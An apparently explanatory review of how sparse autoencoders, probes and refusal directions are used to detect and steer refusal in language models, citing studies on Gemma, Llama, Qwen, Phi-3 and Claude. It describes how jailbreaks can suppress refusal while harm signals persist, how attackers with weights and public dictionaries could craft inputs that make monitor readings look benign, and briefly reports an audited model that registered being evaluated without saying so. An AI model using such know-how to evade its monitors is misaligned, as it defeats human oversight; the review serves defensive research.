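# Sparse autoencoder features and the robustness of refusal and safety monitors in language models

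## How safety systems read and adjust a model's internal state

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists through dozens of layers, and turns the result back into text. To stop a model from helping with something dangerous, developers have mostly trained it to decline and filtered the text that goes in and comes out. Newer methods work on the numbers inside the model, which are called its internal state. Some check this state for signs of a harmful request, and others change it so that the model declines. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are small networks that rewrite the internal state as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. They can serve both purposes because people can label the entries.

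Users still control the input, so they may be able to get around any such system by changing their wording. Judging whether they can requires knowing what the system measures.

### Tokens, layers and directions

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) step, which works on each token separately. Each step uses the current vectors to compute an update, then adds it to them instead of replacing them. The running vector for each token is called the residual stream. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer.

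Qwen3.5-27B has 64 layers, and each activation has 5,120 numbers, according to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a set of SAEs that the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba published for its open models. A request of 100 tokens therefore produces 6,400 residual-stream activations, one for each token at each layer. The model uses the last token's final activation to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats the process.

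Most of the methods below assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, meaning a fixed set of proportions among those 5,120 numbers. If there were only three numbers, the direction would be an arrow in a room, and the further an activation lay along the arrow, the more of the concept it would contain. This assumption fits how the model's layers work, since one layer can write a concept into the residual stream by adding a multiple of its direction, and a later layer can read it with a weighted sum. Activations can also represent more concepts than they have numbers if the directions overlap a little, an idea known as the superposition hypothesis. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason individual concepts are hard to isolate in raw activations. Some concepts may need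 more than one direction, and some researchers now model them as planes or curved surfaces, but nearly every safety tool still uses single directions.

### What refusal training changes

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives and does not consistently refuse requests. In post-training, developers train the model on example conversations, including some in which the right reply to a dangerous request is a refusal. They then usually run reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies and penalises bad ones.

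What does this second stage add? The Qwen Team repeats an argument that Anthropic researchers made in 2025: the base model already represents harmful content, and post-training links that existing concept to a policy of refusing. On this account a refusal has two parts that can fail separately. The model has to register that a request is harmful, and that registration has to set off the refusal. (In several models much of the link runs through a single refusal direction, the average difference between activations on requests the model should refuse and on harmless ones.)

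The account also explains why refusal has gaps. A model can represent a rare kind of harm well even if no training example links that harm to refusal. The Qwen Team looks for such gaps by running its safety training data through an SAE, listing the safety-relevant features that no example activates, and writing new examples to activate them. A jailbreak is an input worded so that a model answers a request it should have learned to refuse. It can exploit one of these gaps, or it can disrupt a link between harm and refusal that the model did learn in training.

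### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes an activation h and computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

W_enc is a grid of weights with one row per feature, so the multiplication gives every feature in the dictionary a raw score. The offsets b_enc shift those scores, and the function f sets most of them to zero. The numbers left in z are the strengths of the active features. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

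h′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by that feature's strength, then adds the results and a fixed offset to produce the reconstruction, h′. The reconstruction error, h − h′, is the part of the original internal state h that the reconstruction doesn't capture.

Training adjusts all the weights to keep both the squared length of the error and a penalty on z for using too many features small. Nobody specifies which concepts the network should find. The penalty and the function f vary between SAEs. The earliest SAEs set negative scores to zero and penalised the sum of the strengths. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, their survey of 138 studies, that this penalty produces sparse codes but also shrinks the strengths that remain. TopK SAEs keep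 a fixed number of the highest scores and discard the rest. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature, leave scores above it unchanged and set scores below it to zero.

In a toy example, the activation is h = (3, 0.2, 2) and the dictionary has five features with invented labels. Both offsets are zero, each encoder row equals the corresponding feature direction, and every feature has a threshold of 0.5.

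| Feature | Label | Direction | Raw score | Strength in z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computer security | (1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Intent to harm | (0, 1, 0) | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 | Request for instructions | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | Cooking | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −1.64 | 0 |
| 5 | French text | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | −1.48 | 0 |

Two features remain active, so the decoder computes 3 × (1, 0, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 0, 2), and the reconstruction error is (0, 0.2, 0). A person looking at the active features would see a request for instructions about computer security, which could come from any student. The weak signal of harmful intent is in the error, but it is also still in h, which the model's later layers use.

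Two points from this example also apply to real dictionaries. First, a strength of zero does not show that the information is absent. Besides thresholds, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe two other causes, splitting and absorption. In splitting, several features share one concept. In absorption, a specialised feature takes over cases that a broader feature should cover, so the broader feature stays at zero for them. Second, a threshold can turn a small movement into a visible change. If the middle number rose from 0.2 to 0.6, feature 2 would switch on and the description of the request would change completely, although h had barely moved. TopK has a similar effect, because whether a feature appears depends on its rank among all the features.

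Real dictionaries are far larger and remain sparse. The one for Qwen3.5-27B has about 80,000 features per layer, of which 50 or 100 are active on any token. For Google's Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained dictionaries with between 16,000 and a million features. They note that SAEs introduce error and miss some features that wider SAEs capture, so what researchers can find depends partly on the dictionary they use. They also note that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. Two common measures are the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction explains, and how much worse the model predicts text when h′ replaces h. In Qwen3 models, He and colleagues found that allowing more active features generally improved the model's predictions but hardly changed the share of variation explained. The second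 measure seems more useful for a safety tool, because a small reconstruction error can matter more than a large one if it affects information the model relies on more.

### Where the labels come from

The features in a trained dictionary have no labels, so researchers interpret each one by looking at the texts that activate it. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) relied heavily on such examples in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and chose them to cover a range of activation strengths. Because any given feature is inactive nearly all the time, they treated inactivity as the default and focused on explaining when the feature was active.

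Nobody can label a million features by hand, so McDougall and colleagues use a language model. They give it some passages where a feature fires and some where it does not, and ask for an explanation. They then give a model the explanation and a shuffled set of passages, ask it to pick out the ones that make the feature fire, and score the explanation by how accurate the picks are. Researchers can also start from a concept by collecting one set of texts that has some property and one that lacks it. They average each feature's strength over each set and keep the features whose averages differ most.

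A feature's label is a guess about what a direction learned in training represents. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* announcement, for example, says that one feature "seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails". Lamsiyah and colleagues call a feature description a hypothesis and grade the evidence for it. They consider support weak if the label rests only on hand-picked activating examples, and moderate if it predicts the feature's behaviour on unseen examples, both positive and negative. For stronger support they ask for hard negatives (texts that seem to fit the label but lack the property), counterexamples, and proof that the label does not fit neighbouring features equally well.

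A monitor can make mistakes if a feature's label doesn't match what the feature tracks. Suppose a feature was labelled "fraud" because its strongest examples were all fraudulent emails, but it tracks urgent language about payments. It would fire on a bank's reminder and miss a patient, chatty swindle. High scores from automated labelling don't guarantee that labels are accurate. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a control in which SAEs trained on models with random weights, which had learned nothing, received overall scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models in several settings.

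A label based on inputs also doesn't show what the feature does to the output, which has to be tested by intervening on the feature. In one Qwen3 model, the Qwen Team traced a reply that had slipped from English into Chinese to a strongly active feature, number 6159. Suppressing it removed the Chinese while preserving the reply. This is better evidence than a list of example texts, but an intervention can succeed without showing how the model normally produces its behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route that the model did not use before the edit.

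### Probes, mean differences and steering

A linear probe doesn't use the dictionary. It computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers plus an offset, w · h + b, and its designer fits the weights to labelled examples so that harmful ones score high. With w = (0, 2, 1) and b = −3, the toy activation (3, 0.2, 2) gives 0.4 + 2 − 3 = −0.6, which the S-shaped logistic function converts to a probability of about 0.35. A monitor that flags anything above 0.5 doesn't flag this activation. The activation (3, 1.2, 2) gives 1.4, a probability of about 0.80, so the monitor flags it.

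The probe uses all of h, including the part that the SAE discarded. The discarded 0.2 contributed 0.4 to the score. But the probe needs labelled examples from the start, outputs only a number with no explanation, and will use anything that happened to separate the two sets in training.

A difference in means is even simpler. Suppose two requests the model should refuse produce the activations (4, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 5), and two harmless requests produce (3, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 3). The averages are (3, 2, 4) and (2, 0, 2), and subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (1, 2, 2). With thousands of numbers per activation and a few hundred requests, the same subtraction gives a refusal direction. Safety systems can use this direction to detect requests the model should refuse, by measuring how far a new activation lies along it, or to intervene by adjusting the activation along it.

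Steering intervenes on the model as it runs by replacing the activation h with h + αd, where d is a direction and α is a chosen strength. With d = (1, 2, 2) and α = 0.5, the toy activation becomes (3.5, 1.2, 3), and the remaining layers use this new value. A negative α shifts the activation in the opposite direction. Steering does not change the model's weights, so an operator can switch it on for one request and off for the next.

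An SAE feature's direction can serve as d. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe changing the feature's strength by adding only the decoded change to the original activation, which preserves the reconstruction error. In the toy example, raising feature 2 from 0 to 2 this way gives (3, 2.2, 2). A careless method is to encode the activation, change the strength in z, and replace the activation with the decoded result. That gives (3, 2, 2) and loses the 0.2 that the SAE had missed. In a real model, the error can contain a lot that the model needs, so when a steered model performs badly, the cause may be the reconstruction rather than the feature.

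A simpler method outscored one based on SAE features on one benchmark for steering the language of a model's replies, which Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss. A plain difference in means scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance, against 42.3 for a difference in means taken over SAE features. The two methods used different layers, so the gap cannot be attributed to the SAE alone. The advantage of an SAE's dictionary is that it lets people look for things they had not thought to label beforehand.

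Researchers turned to SAEs because single neurons, the units inside the MLP steps, each seemed to respond to unrelated things. Recent work questions this. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as SAEs do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can study networks directly instead of untangling them first. If these results hold up, safety systems may come to use neurons in place of SAE features. It would still be an open question whether rewording a prompt changes what these systems detect, since a neuron's activity also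 depends on the input.

### Three uses in safety

Developers put these tools to work in detection, in steering and in auditing.

An activation monitor is a detector that reads a model's activations instead of or as well as its text. It can use activations that the model already computes. The toxicity detector in *Qwen-Scope* is a simple example. For each of 13 languages, the Qwen Team took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts, counted how often each feature fired on the two sets, and kept the few features with the largest gap. The detector flags a text if any of those features fires on any token. On held-out English texts it reached an F1 score above 0.90, a respectable result for a rule with no trained classifier. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of toxic texts that the detector catches, and 1 is perfect.) Features chosen on English worked well for Russian and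 French but much less well for Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic, which suggests that they respond partly to how English speakers express toxicity. The writers of the test texts were not trying to avoid the detector, so these results don't show how well it handles deliberate evasion.

Neurons can also serve as detectors. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used selected neurons in open-weight models to detect harmful text. The neurons mostly outperformed keyword and similarity searches, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still.

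Steering towards refusal changes the reply itself. He et al. identified features that were active while a Qwen3 model was refusing, strengthened them, and showed that this can push the model to refuse. They aimed to make it refuse every request, harmful or harmless, and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as an apology. This is adequate evidence that the features have an effect, but the method would be useless in a product because of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A usable defence has to decide when to steer, and if it decides by reading the activations, it can be no more reliable than that reading.

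Auditors examine a model before release, using inputs they choose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a relative of the SAE in which one language model describes an activation in words and a second rebuilds the activation from the description. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method found cases where the model's activations indicated that it was being evaluated but its text did not, so an auditor who read only the text would have taken its behaviour at face value.

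Demand for all three uses is growing. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team in December, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. When a model writes down less of its reasoning, a monitor has to get more information from the activations. Lindsey's team also uses model internals to investigate misbehaviour after it happens.

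### The worry about wording

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) describe two possible attacks in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. A user might craft an input that keeps the refusal mechanism from triggering, or one whose SAE reading looks benign when the request is not. Their tests bear mainly on the second attack, because they found that SAE readings were unstable under very small changes to the input.

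If the model fails to refuse a harmful request but the monitor reads its internal state accurately, the monitor can still stop the reply, which is why a separate monitor is worth having. If the monitor misreads the state but the model refuses anyway, little harm follows beyond a false log entry. The dangerous case is when both fail at once, and how often that happens depends on how far the two mechanisms rely on the same signal. A monitor that reads the refusal direction will probably miss the same inputs that fail to trigger refusal. A monitor that reads the subject of the request, or the reply as the model writes it, is more likely to fail on different inputs. In a system that steers only when a feature fires, a single misreading is enough to cause failure, because steering never starts if the reading looks harmless.

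Every defence of this kind assumes that inputs with the same meaning produce similar readings. SAE training does not enforce this. Its objective rewards accurate reconstruction with few features on ordinary text, and has no term that keeps readings similar when someone rephrases a sentence to exploit the SAE's dictionary of features.

### Who can do what

A user who can only send text to a model sees its replies and little else. The user can reword a refused request and learn something from each refusal. But every attempt passes through the provider's detectors, and the provider can log the attempts, slow them down or close the account.

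A person who has a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can run it on their own machine. They can read every activation, calculate how a change of input would change a given feature, and make unlimited attempts unobserved. An activation monitor offers no protection against this person because it is a separate program that they can leave out. The only remaining safeguards are those built into the weights, and the person can edit the weights to weaken the model's refusals.

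A mixed case between these two matters more for monitors. Li and colleagues change only the input, because an attacker can manipulate text far more easily than activations, but they use the model's weights and the SAE to find suitable changes. An outsider could do the same to a commercial service built on an open model by working out the changes on a private copy and then entering the resulting text into the service. The weights alone would let the outsider test attacks on refusal, but testing attacks on a feature-based monitor would also require the monitor's SAE or one close to it.

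Many SAE dictionaries are public. McDougall and colleagues released theirs under a permissive licence, the Qwen Team published SAEs for seven models, and Neuronpedia hosts Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) with a demonstration of safety-relevant features in Gemma 3. The case for publishing is strong, because researchers outside the large companies could hardly measure the weaknesses of feature-based defences without open models and dictionaries to test. McDougall and colleagues also hope that others will take up problems such as detecting and fixing jailbreaks.

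Comparisons between test results need to account for how much access the attacker had. Testers in laboratory studies of open models usually have the model's weights, the autoencoder's dictionary and unlimited attempts, so a defence that fails such a test might still hold against attackers who can only send prompts. Outsiders attacking a closed commercial monitor do not know which layer it reads or what weights it uses, so a low evasion rate reflects both the stability of the monitor's signal and the secrecy of these details, which protects the monitor only until they leak.

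## How refusal is represented in Gemma, Llama and Claude

Much of the research on how models refuse builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which reported that one direction controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models. The models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families and had 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed the difference in means between 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at every layer and at each of the template tokens, the fixed markers between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. By that point, the attention steps have had a chance to gather information from the whole request. They then kept the candidate direction that controlled refusal best on a separate set of examples.

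Adding the chosen direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. When a user asked one Gemma model for three benefits of yoga, it replied that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests. Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

The result held across many models, but it proves less than the paper's title suggests. The selection step looked for a direction that worked, so the experiment shows that each model has an effective direction but doesn't rule out others. Wollschläger and colleagues later found families of directions that can each control refusal, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages. The experiment also doesn't explain how a model gets from the words of a request to the refusal direction. For safety systems, this matters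 more than the number of directions, because the user controls the words.

### From harm to refusal

Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, worked backwards from the refusal direction in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. They measured how far the activation at layer 15 lay along the direction r, then calculated how small changes at layer 5 would alter that measurement. In symbols, they computed the gradient

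g = ∂(r · h₁₅) / ∂h₅

and scored each SAE feature at layer 5 by g · d, where d is the feature's direction. A high positive score means that strengthening the feature should push the model towards refusal, and a negative score means that it should push the model away.

They tried this on three borderline requests that the model normally answers: how to plan a hug, how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium, and how to get a client to pay for a service. The top feature for the hug concerned sexual content. Features for death and infectious disease scored highly for the experiment, and features for scams and fakes scored highly for the payment. Strengthening one of these features on the tokens of the request often made the model refuse, and the refusal matched the feature's topic. With the scam feature strengthened, the model refused to explain how to scam people, although the request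 was about an ordinary payment. The features with the most negative scores for the hug concerned innocent readings, such as greetings and farewells.

One reader of the post pointed out that the wording of a refusal is weak evidence of its cause, because a model may start to refuse and only then produce a reason. The gradient scores don't have this problem, and randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on the refusal measurement. Still, this was a short project with three handwritten requests and an arbitrarily chosen layer, so it illustrates the mechanism better than it measures how often the mechanism operates.

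Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a larger test on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven categories of harm, they took features whose directions lay close to the refusal direction and ranked them by their estimated effect on whether the reply began with "I", the usual first word of a refusal. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared on the list for every category. Yeo and colleagues called these refusal features, and called those that appeared for only some categories harm features. This sorting relies on what the features do, so it avoids misleading labels.

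If the harm features drive the refusal features, weakening the harm features should also weaken the refusal features. To test this, Yeo and colleagues weakened the harm features, let the rest of the model run, and measured the refusal features at the end of the prompt. They calculated the fractional drop, (A − A′)/A, where A is the normal strength of the refusal features and A′ is their strength after the intervention. As a control, they repeated the test with 100 times as many randomly chosen features in place of the harm features.

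| Model | Features weakened | Fall in refusal features | Fall in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Harm | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Random | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harm | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The random features serve as a control, because any large disturbance inside a model might disrupt refusal. In Gemma they had about a tenth of the effect of the harm features, though there were far more of them. The contrast is less clear in Llama, where some of the 0.51 probably comes from general disruption. But the random features hardly changed the probability of "I" in either model, so there is good evidence that harm features drive refusal.

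About half the strength of the refusal features remained, which suggests that they have other inputs. The method could have missed some of these because it only considered candidates close to the refusal direction. It would probably also miss features for harms that the model represents but has not linked to refusal, and those features could be very useful to a monitor.

### Eleven directions, one control

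Models also refuse for reasons that have little to do with harm, such as when a request is too vague, needs abilities they lack, or treats them as people. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected eleven kinds of refusal from four benchmarks. Six concerned safety or content policy, two the model's abilities, and two unclear requests, while the last consisted of harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. They computed a separate direction for each kind in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, using 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 that did not.

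Joad and colleagues compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In Gemma, typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees. Chance differences between small samples can't explain angles this large, because when they recomputed the direction for one kind of refusal from fresh prompts, the average similarity was above 0.95.

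Some of the difference may come from the subjects of the prompts. A difference in means captures anything that distinguishes two sets of texts, and requests about crime differ from incomplete requests in many ways besides the refusal they call for. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, reports this problem in another setting, where a difference in means had captured information about topics and about how recent the events in a question were.

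To test whether the directions have different effects, Joad and colleagues steered each model along all eleven and gave it 200 prompts. These comprised 50 harmful requests that the unsteered model refused, 50 harmful requests that it answered, 50 harmless requests that it refused, and 50 harmless requests that it answered. The unsteered model was therefore right on exactly half of the prompts. "Harmful" here covers everything the model should decline, including impossible requests. For four of the directions, the table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, followed by the percentage of harmless prompts refused.

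| Steering direction | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crime | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 |
| Treating the model as a person | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 |
| Unsupported abilities | 98 / 97 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 100 |
| Incomplete requests | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 |

Steering barely improved accuracy. Across all eleven directions and all three models, the share of correct decisions stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%. These figures overstate how alike the directions are, because they come from steering strengths so high that a model refuses nearly everything whichever direction is used. At lower strengths, refusal and over-refusal also rose together, although the directions for unclear requests and missing abilities took effect a little more gradually.

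A toy model shows how directions 60 degrees apart can act as one control. Suppose an activation has three numbers. The first is a general refusal signal, and the model refuses if it is above 2. The second makes a refusal talk about harm, and the third makes it talk about the model's limits. The direction for crime is (1, 1, 0) and the direction for unsupported abilities is (1, 0, 1). Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine similarity is 1/(√2 × √2) = 0.5. Steering along either one with strength α adds α to the refusal signal:

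| Request and unsteered behaviour | Refusal signal | With α = 0.75 | With α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 3 | 3.75 | 4.5 |
| Harmless, refused | 2.5 | 3.25 | 4 |
| Harmful, answered | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Harmless, answered | 1 | 1.75 | 2.5 |

Without steering, the model gets two of the four requests right. With steering at 0.75, it also refuses the harmful request it previously answered, so it gets three right. At 1.5, it refuses everything and gets two right again. Both directions produce the same scores and differ only in how the refusals are worded.

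Steering raises every request's score by the same amount, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold for refusal. It can't change the order of the requests, so no steering strength can make this model answer the harmless request at 2.5 while refusing the harmful one at 1.5. Later layers in real models can respond to steering in more complicated ways, but the results of Joad and colleagues look a lot like this. That is a bad sign for any defence that raises refusal features on every request.

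The wording of refusals varied with the direction used for steering. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the direction for treating the model as a person, all of its refusals cited its limitations. With the direction for crime, 88% cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, which often gave safety reasons even when the direction had nothing to do with safety.

SAE features offer an explanation. For each kind of refusal in Gemma and Llama, Joad and colleagues found the features that fired much more often on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. A small core of features recurred across the eleven kinds. A long tail of others appeared in only one or a few kinds, including features for legal disclaimers and for curt replies such as "I don't understand". The core corresponds to the first number in the toy model, and the tail to the other two.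 Steering with the average direction of the top ten features reproduced the trade-off, while steering with random features had much weaker and less consistent effects.

The core does not account for all refusals. Removing the safety direction suppressed safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were unclear or beyond its abilities. The analysis also covers only the token just before the reply, so it could miss harm features that fired earlier, on the words of the request.

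### Features that accompany refusal and features that cause it

If a refusal direction combines several features, some of them may not contribute to the refusal. Kazei's November 2026 study found an example in Qwen3-1.7B, though for a different kind of refusal, in which the model declines a factual question instead of making up an answer. The model refused 147 of 784 questions and answered 402 incorrectly. Kazei trained a linear probe to separate the refusals from the wrong answers and used one of the *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries to break the probe's direction into features.

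Most of the features concerned tone, such as hedging, official language, politeness and apology. The apology feature fired on 97% of refusals, but strengthening it never made a reply open with an apology. Another, feature 2191, promotes the word "As", which usually begins this model's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff…"). Strengthening it made a refusal opening the most likely first word in all 30 of the wrong answers that Kazei tested.

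Even so, only about a third of those replies turned into refusals. The others opened with the stock phrase and then answered the question. Kazei got about the same proportion of refusals by making the reply start with the phrase without changing the activations, so the feature seems to control the opening and little else. Studies that count a reply as a refusal whenever it contains a stock phrase can therefore mistake answers for refusals.

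Kazei ran the full causal test only on feature 2191, so the evidence about the other features is mostly correlational. The dictionary also captured only about half of the variation in these activations. Kazei ran the test at the last layer, next to the output, where one would expect to find features that determine the next word. Kazei did not test whether refusals of harmful requests work the same way.

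A monitor that read the apology feature would catch nearly all of this model's refusals, but strengthening the feature would not cause refusals. Feature 2191 has a strong effect on refusal but is a poor detector of it, because it also fired on 49% of the wrong answers. Developers therefore can't assume that a feature useful for monitoring will also be useful for steering.

### The refusal pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku

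In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model the company released in October 2024. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, with 30 million features. An SAE reconstructs an activation at one layer, whereas a transcoder learns to reproduce what the MLP steps add to the residual stream. This lets researchers estimate how strongly a feature in one layer contributes to a feature in a later one, and graph the features that led to a particular word.

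One example is a request for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude will advertise either product alone, but it refuses to advertise the combination because mixing them produces a toxic gas. The model has to infer the danger from the combination, since both are ordinary household products and a filter for dangerous words would probably miss the request.

To see the general pattern, Lindsey and colleagues traced the inputs and outputs of a feature that fires on many kinds of harmful request. The features feeding into it mostly represented particular dangers, such as backdoors in hacking, and fired on ordinary text as well as in conversations with a user. It fed into refusal features deeper in the model. Graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts supported this pattern. Several dozen features were consistently influential, and they fell loosely into several groups by meaning,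 which suggests something more complicated than a single yes-or-no direction.

Transcoders trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. This fits the idea that post-training connects refusal to harms the model already represents. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that this connection runs through a general harmful-request feature. A jailbreak can succeed if that feature activates only after the model has begun to comply.

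Anthropic's November 2025 *Circuits Updates*, which presents preliminary work, reports a related mechanism when Claude 3.5 Haiku withholds information without openly refusing. The model answered all 129 multiple-choice questions in a test correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when researchers added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, so the model usually still represented which option was right. Harm-detection features interacted with a "refuse and redirect" feature in the attention steps, which stopped the model from carrying the right answer forward.

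Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature brought accuracy back to 93%, but suppressing the harm-detection feature the researchers had identified did not reliably do so. Anthropic suggests that harm detection may be spread over more features and layers than the response to it. If so, an attacker would have to disturb more of the model to hide the harm from a monitor than to prevent the refusal.

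These methods have clear limits. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) for April describes a failure. The model refused both a plain and a disguised version of a dangerous request, but the specific feature that drove the first refusal played no visible part in the second. When the researchers traced the harmful-request features backwards for the disguised version, they mostly reached error terms, the part of the computation that the transcoder fails to capture. The model also refused a harmless question in the same disguise, so the odd wording may have contributed to the refusal.

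Feature labels can be misleading, according to the same update. One feature appeared to be specifically about making bombs because the public example texts were too narrow. On more varied texts, it also fired on usernames, computer code and an emoji.

### When a model registers harm and does not refuse

The evidence for separate harm and refusal signals is uneven across models. The claim that one direction can control refusal covers open models with up to 72 billion parameters. But the studies that measured how harm features affect refusal features, traced refusal to early features, and found that eleven directions act as one control all used open models with 9 billion parameters or fewer. Joad and colleagues make no claim about models above 70 billion. Kazei's result about the opening word comes from an even smaller model. The work on Claude 3.5 Haiku supports the broad path from specific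 harms to refusal but doesn't include comparable measurements of the directions, and Anthropic has released several generations of models since.

Within those limits, the studies agree that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *Minionese* summarises work by Zhao and colleagues, who found a harm direction on the tokens of the request and a separate refusal direction on the template tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal but left the harm signal in place. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the Haiku research, describes a jailbreak in which the model recognised that the request was dangerous well before it refused.

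Yeo and colleagues, who also used refusal features to detect jailbreaks, measured how much successful jailbreaks weaken the refusal and harm features. They took harmful requests reworded to look harmless and compared each with a plain version that the model refused. When the rewording succeeded against Llama, the refusal features were 40% weaker than on the plain version and the harm features were 10% weaker. In Gemma, they were 73% and 49% weaker. A monitor based on the harm features would have kept most of its signal in Llama but lost about half of it in Gemma.

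A harm detector can therefore work where refusal fails, but how well it works depends on the model and on which tokens it reads. If a jailbreak delays the harm signal until the model has started its reply, a detector that reads only the user's message will miss it, so the detector also needs to read the reply as the model writes it.

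## Microsoft's attempt to strengthen refusal in Phi-3 Mini

If a few features control refusal, an operator could make a model safer by amplifying them, without retraining it. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), O'Brien, of the research group EleutherAI, and Majercak and other Microsoft researchers tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small open model that Microsoft had already trained extensively for safety. The steered model refused many more jailbreaks, but it also refused many more harmless requests and became much worse at mathematics and general knowledge.

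### From one refusal to one feature

O'Brien and colleagues trained TopK SAEs at every sixth layer and used the one at layer 6 of 32 because its training loss was far lower than the others'. Its dictionary has 24,576 features, and 32 of them are active on each token.

To find candidates, the Microsoft team gave the model one plainly dangerous request and listed the 52 features that fired on at least two tokens of its refusal. The list was short because few features fire on each token, so a short reply can activate only a small part of the dictionary, and because the two-token rule removed any feature that fired only once. The method needs no labelled data, but it works only if the features that drive refusal are active while the model writes the refusal.

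They then fixed each candidate feature in turn at a strength of 12 and ran the model on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that includes many jailbreaks. Without steering, the model refused 57.5% of the unsafe prompts. Only 13 of the 52 features raised that rate, some by less than a percentage point, and another lowered it to 35%. Most features that fire during a refusal evidently don't promote it.

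Steering with feature 22373 had the largest effect, making the model refuse 97% of unsafe prompts and 65% of safe ones. With feature 20528, it refused 84% of unsafe prompts and 18% of safe ones. O'Brien and colleagues chose feature 22373 for their main tests, although it made refusals less selective. The gap between the two refusal rates was 52 points without steering, but it fell to 32 with feature 22373 and rose to about 67 with feature 20528.

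### Gains and losses at two strengths

Fixing a feature's strength at a constant c is called clamping. Because O'Brien and colleagues add the reconstruction error back afterwards, the new activation is

h′ = h + (c − z)d

where z is the feature's normal strength on that token and d is its direction. If the feature already has a strength of 5, clamping it to 12 adds 7d. If the feature is off, clamping adds the full 12d. The largest push therefore goes to tokens on which the feature would normally be silent, including most harmless text.

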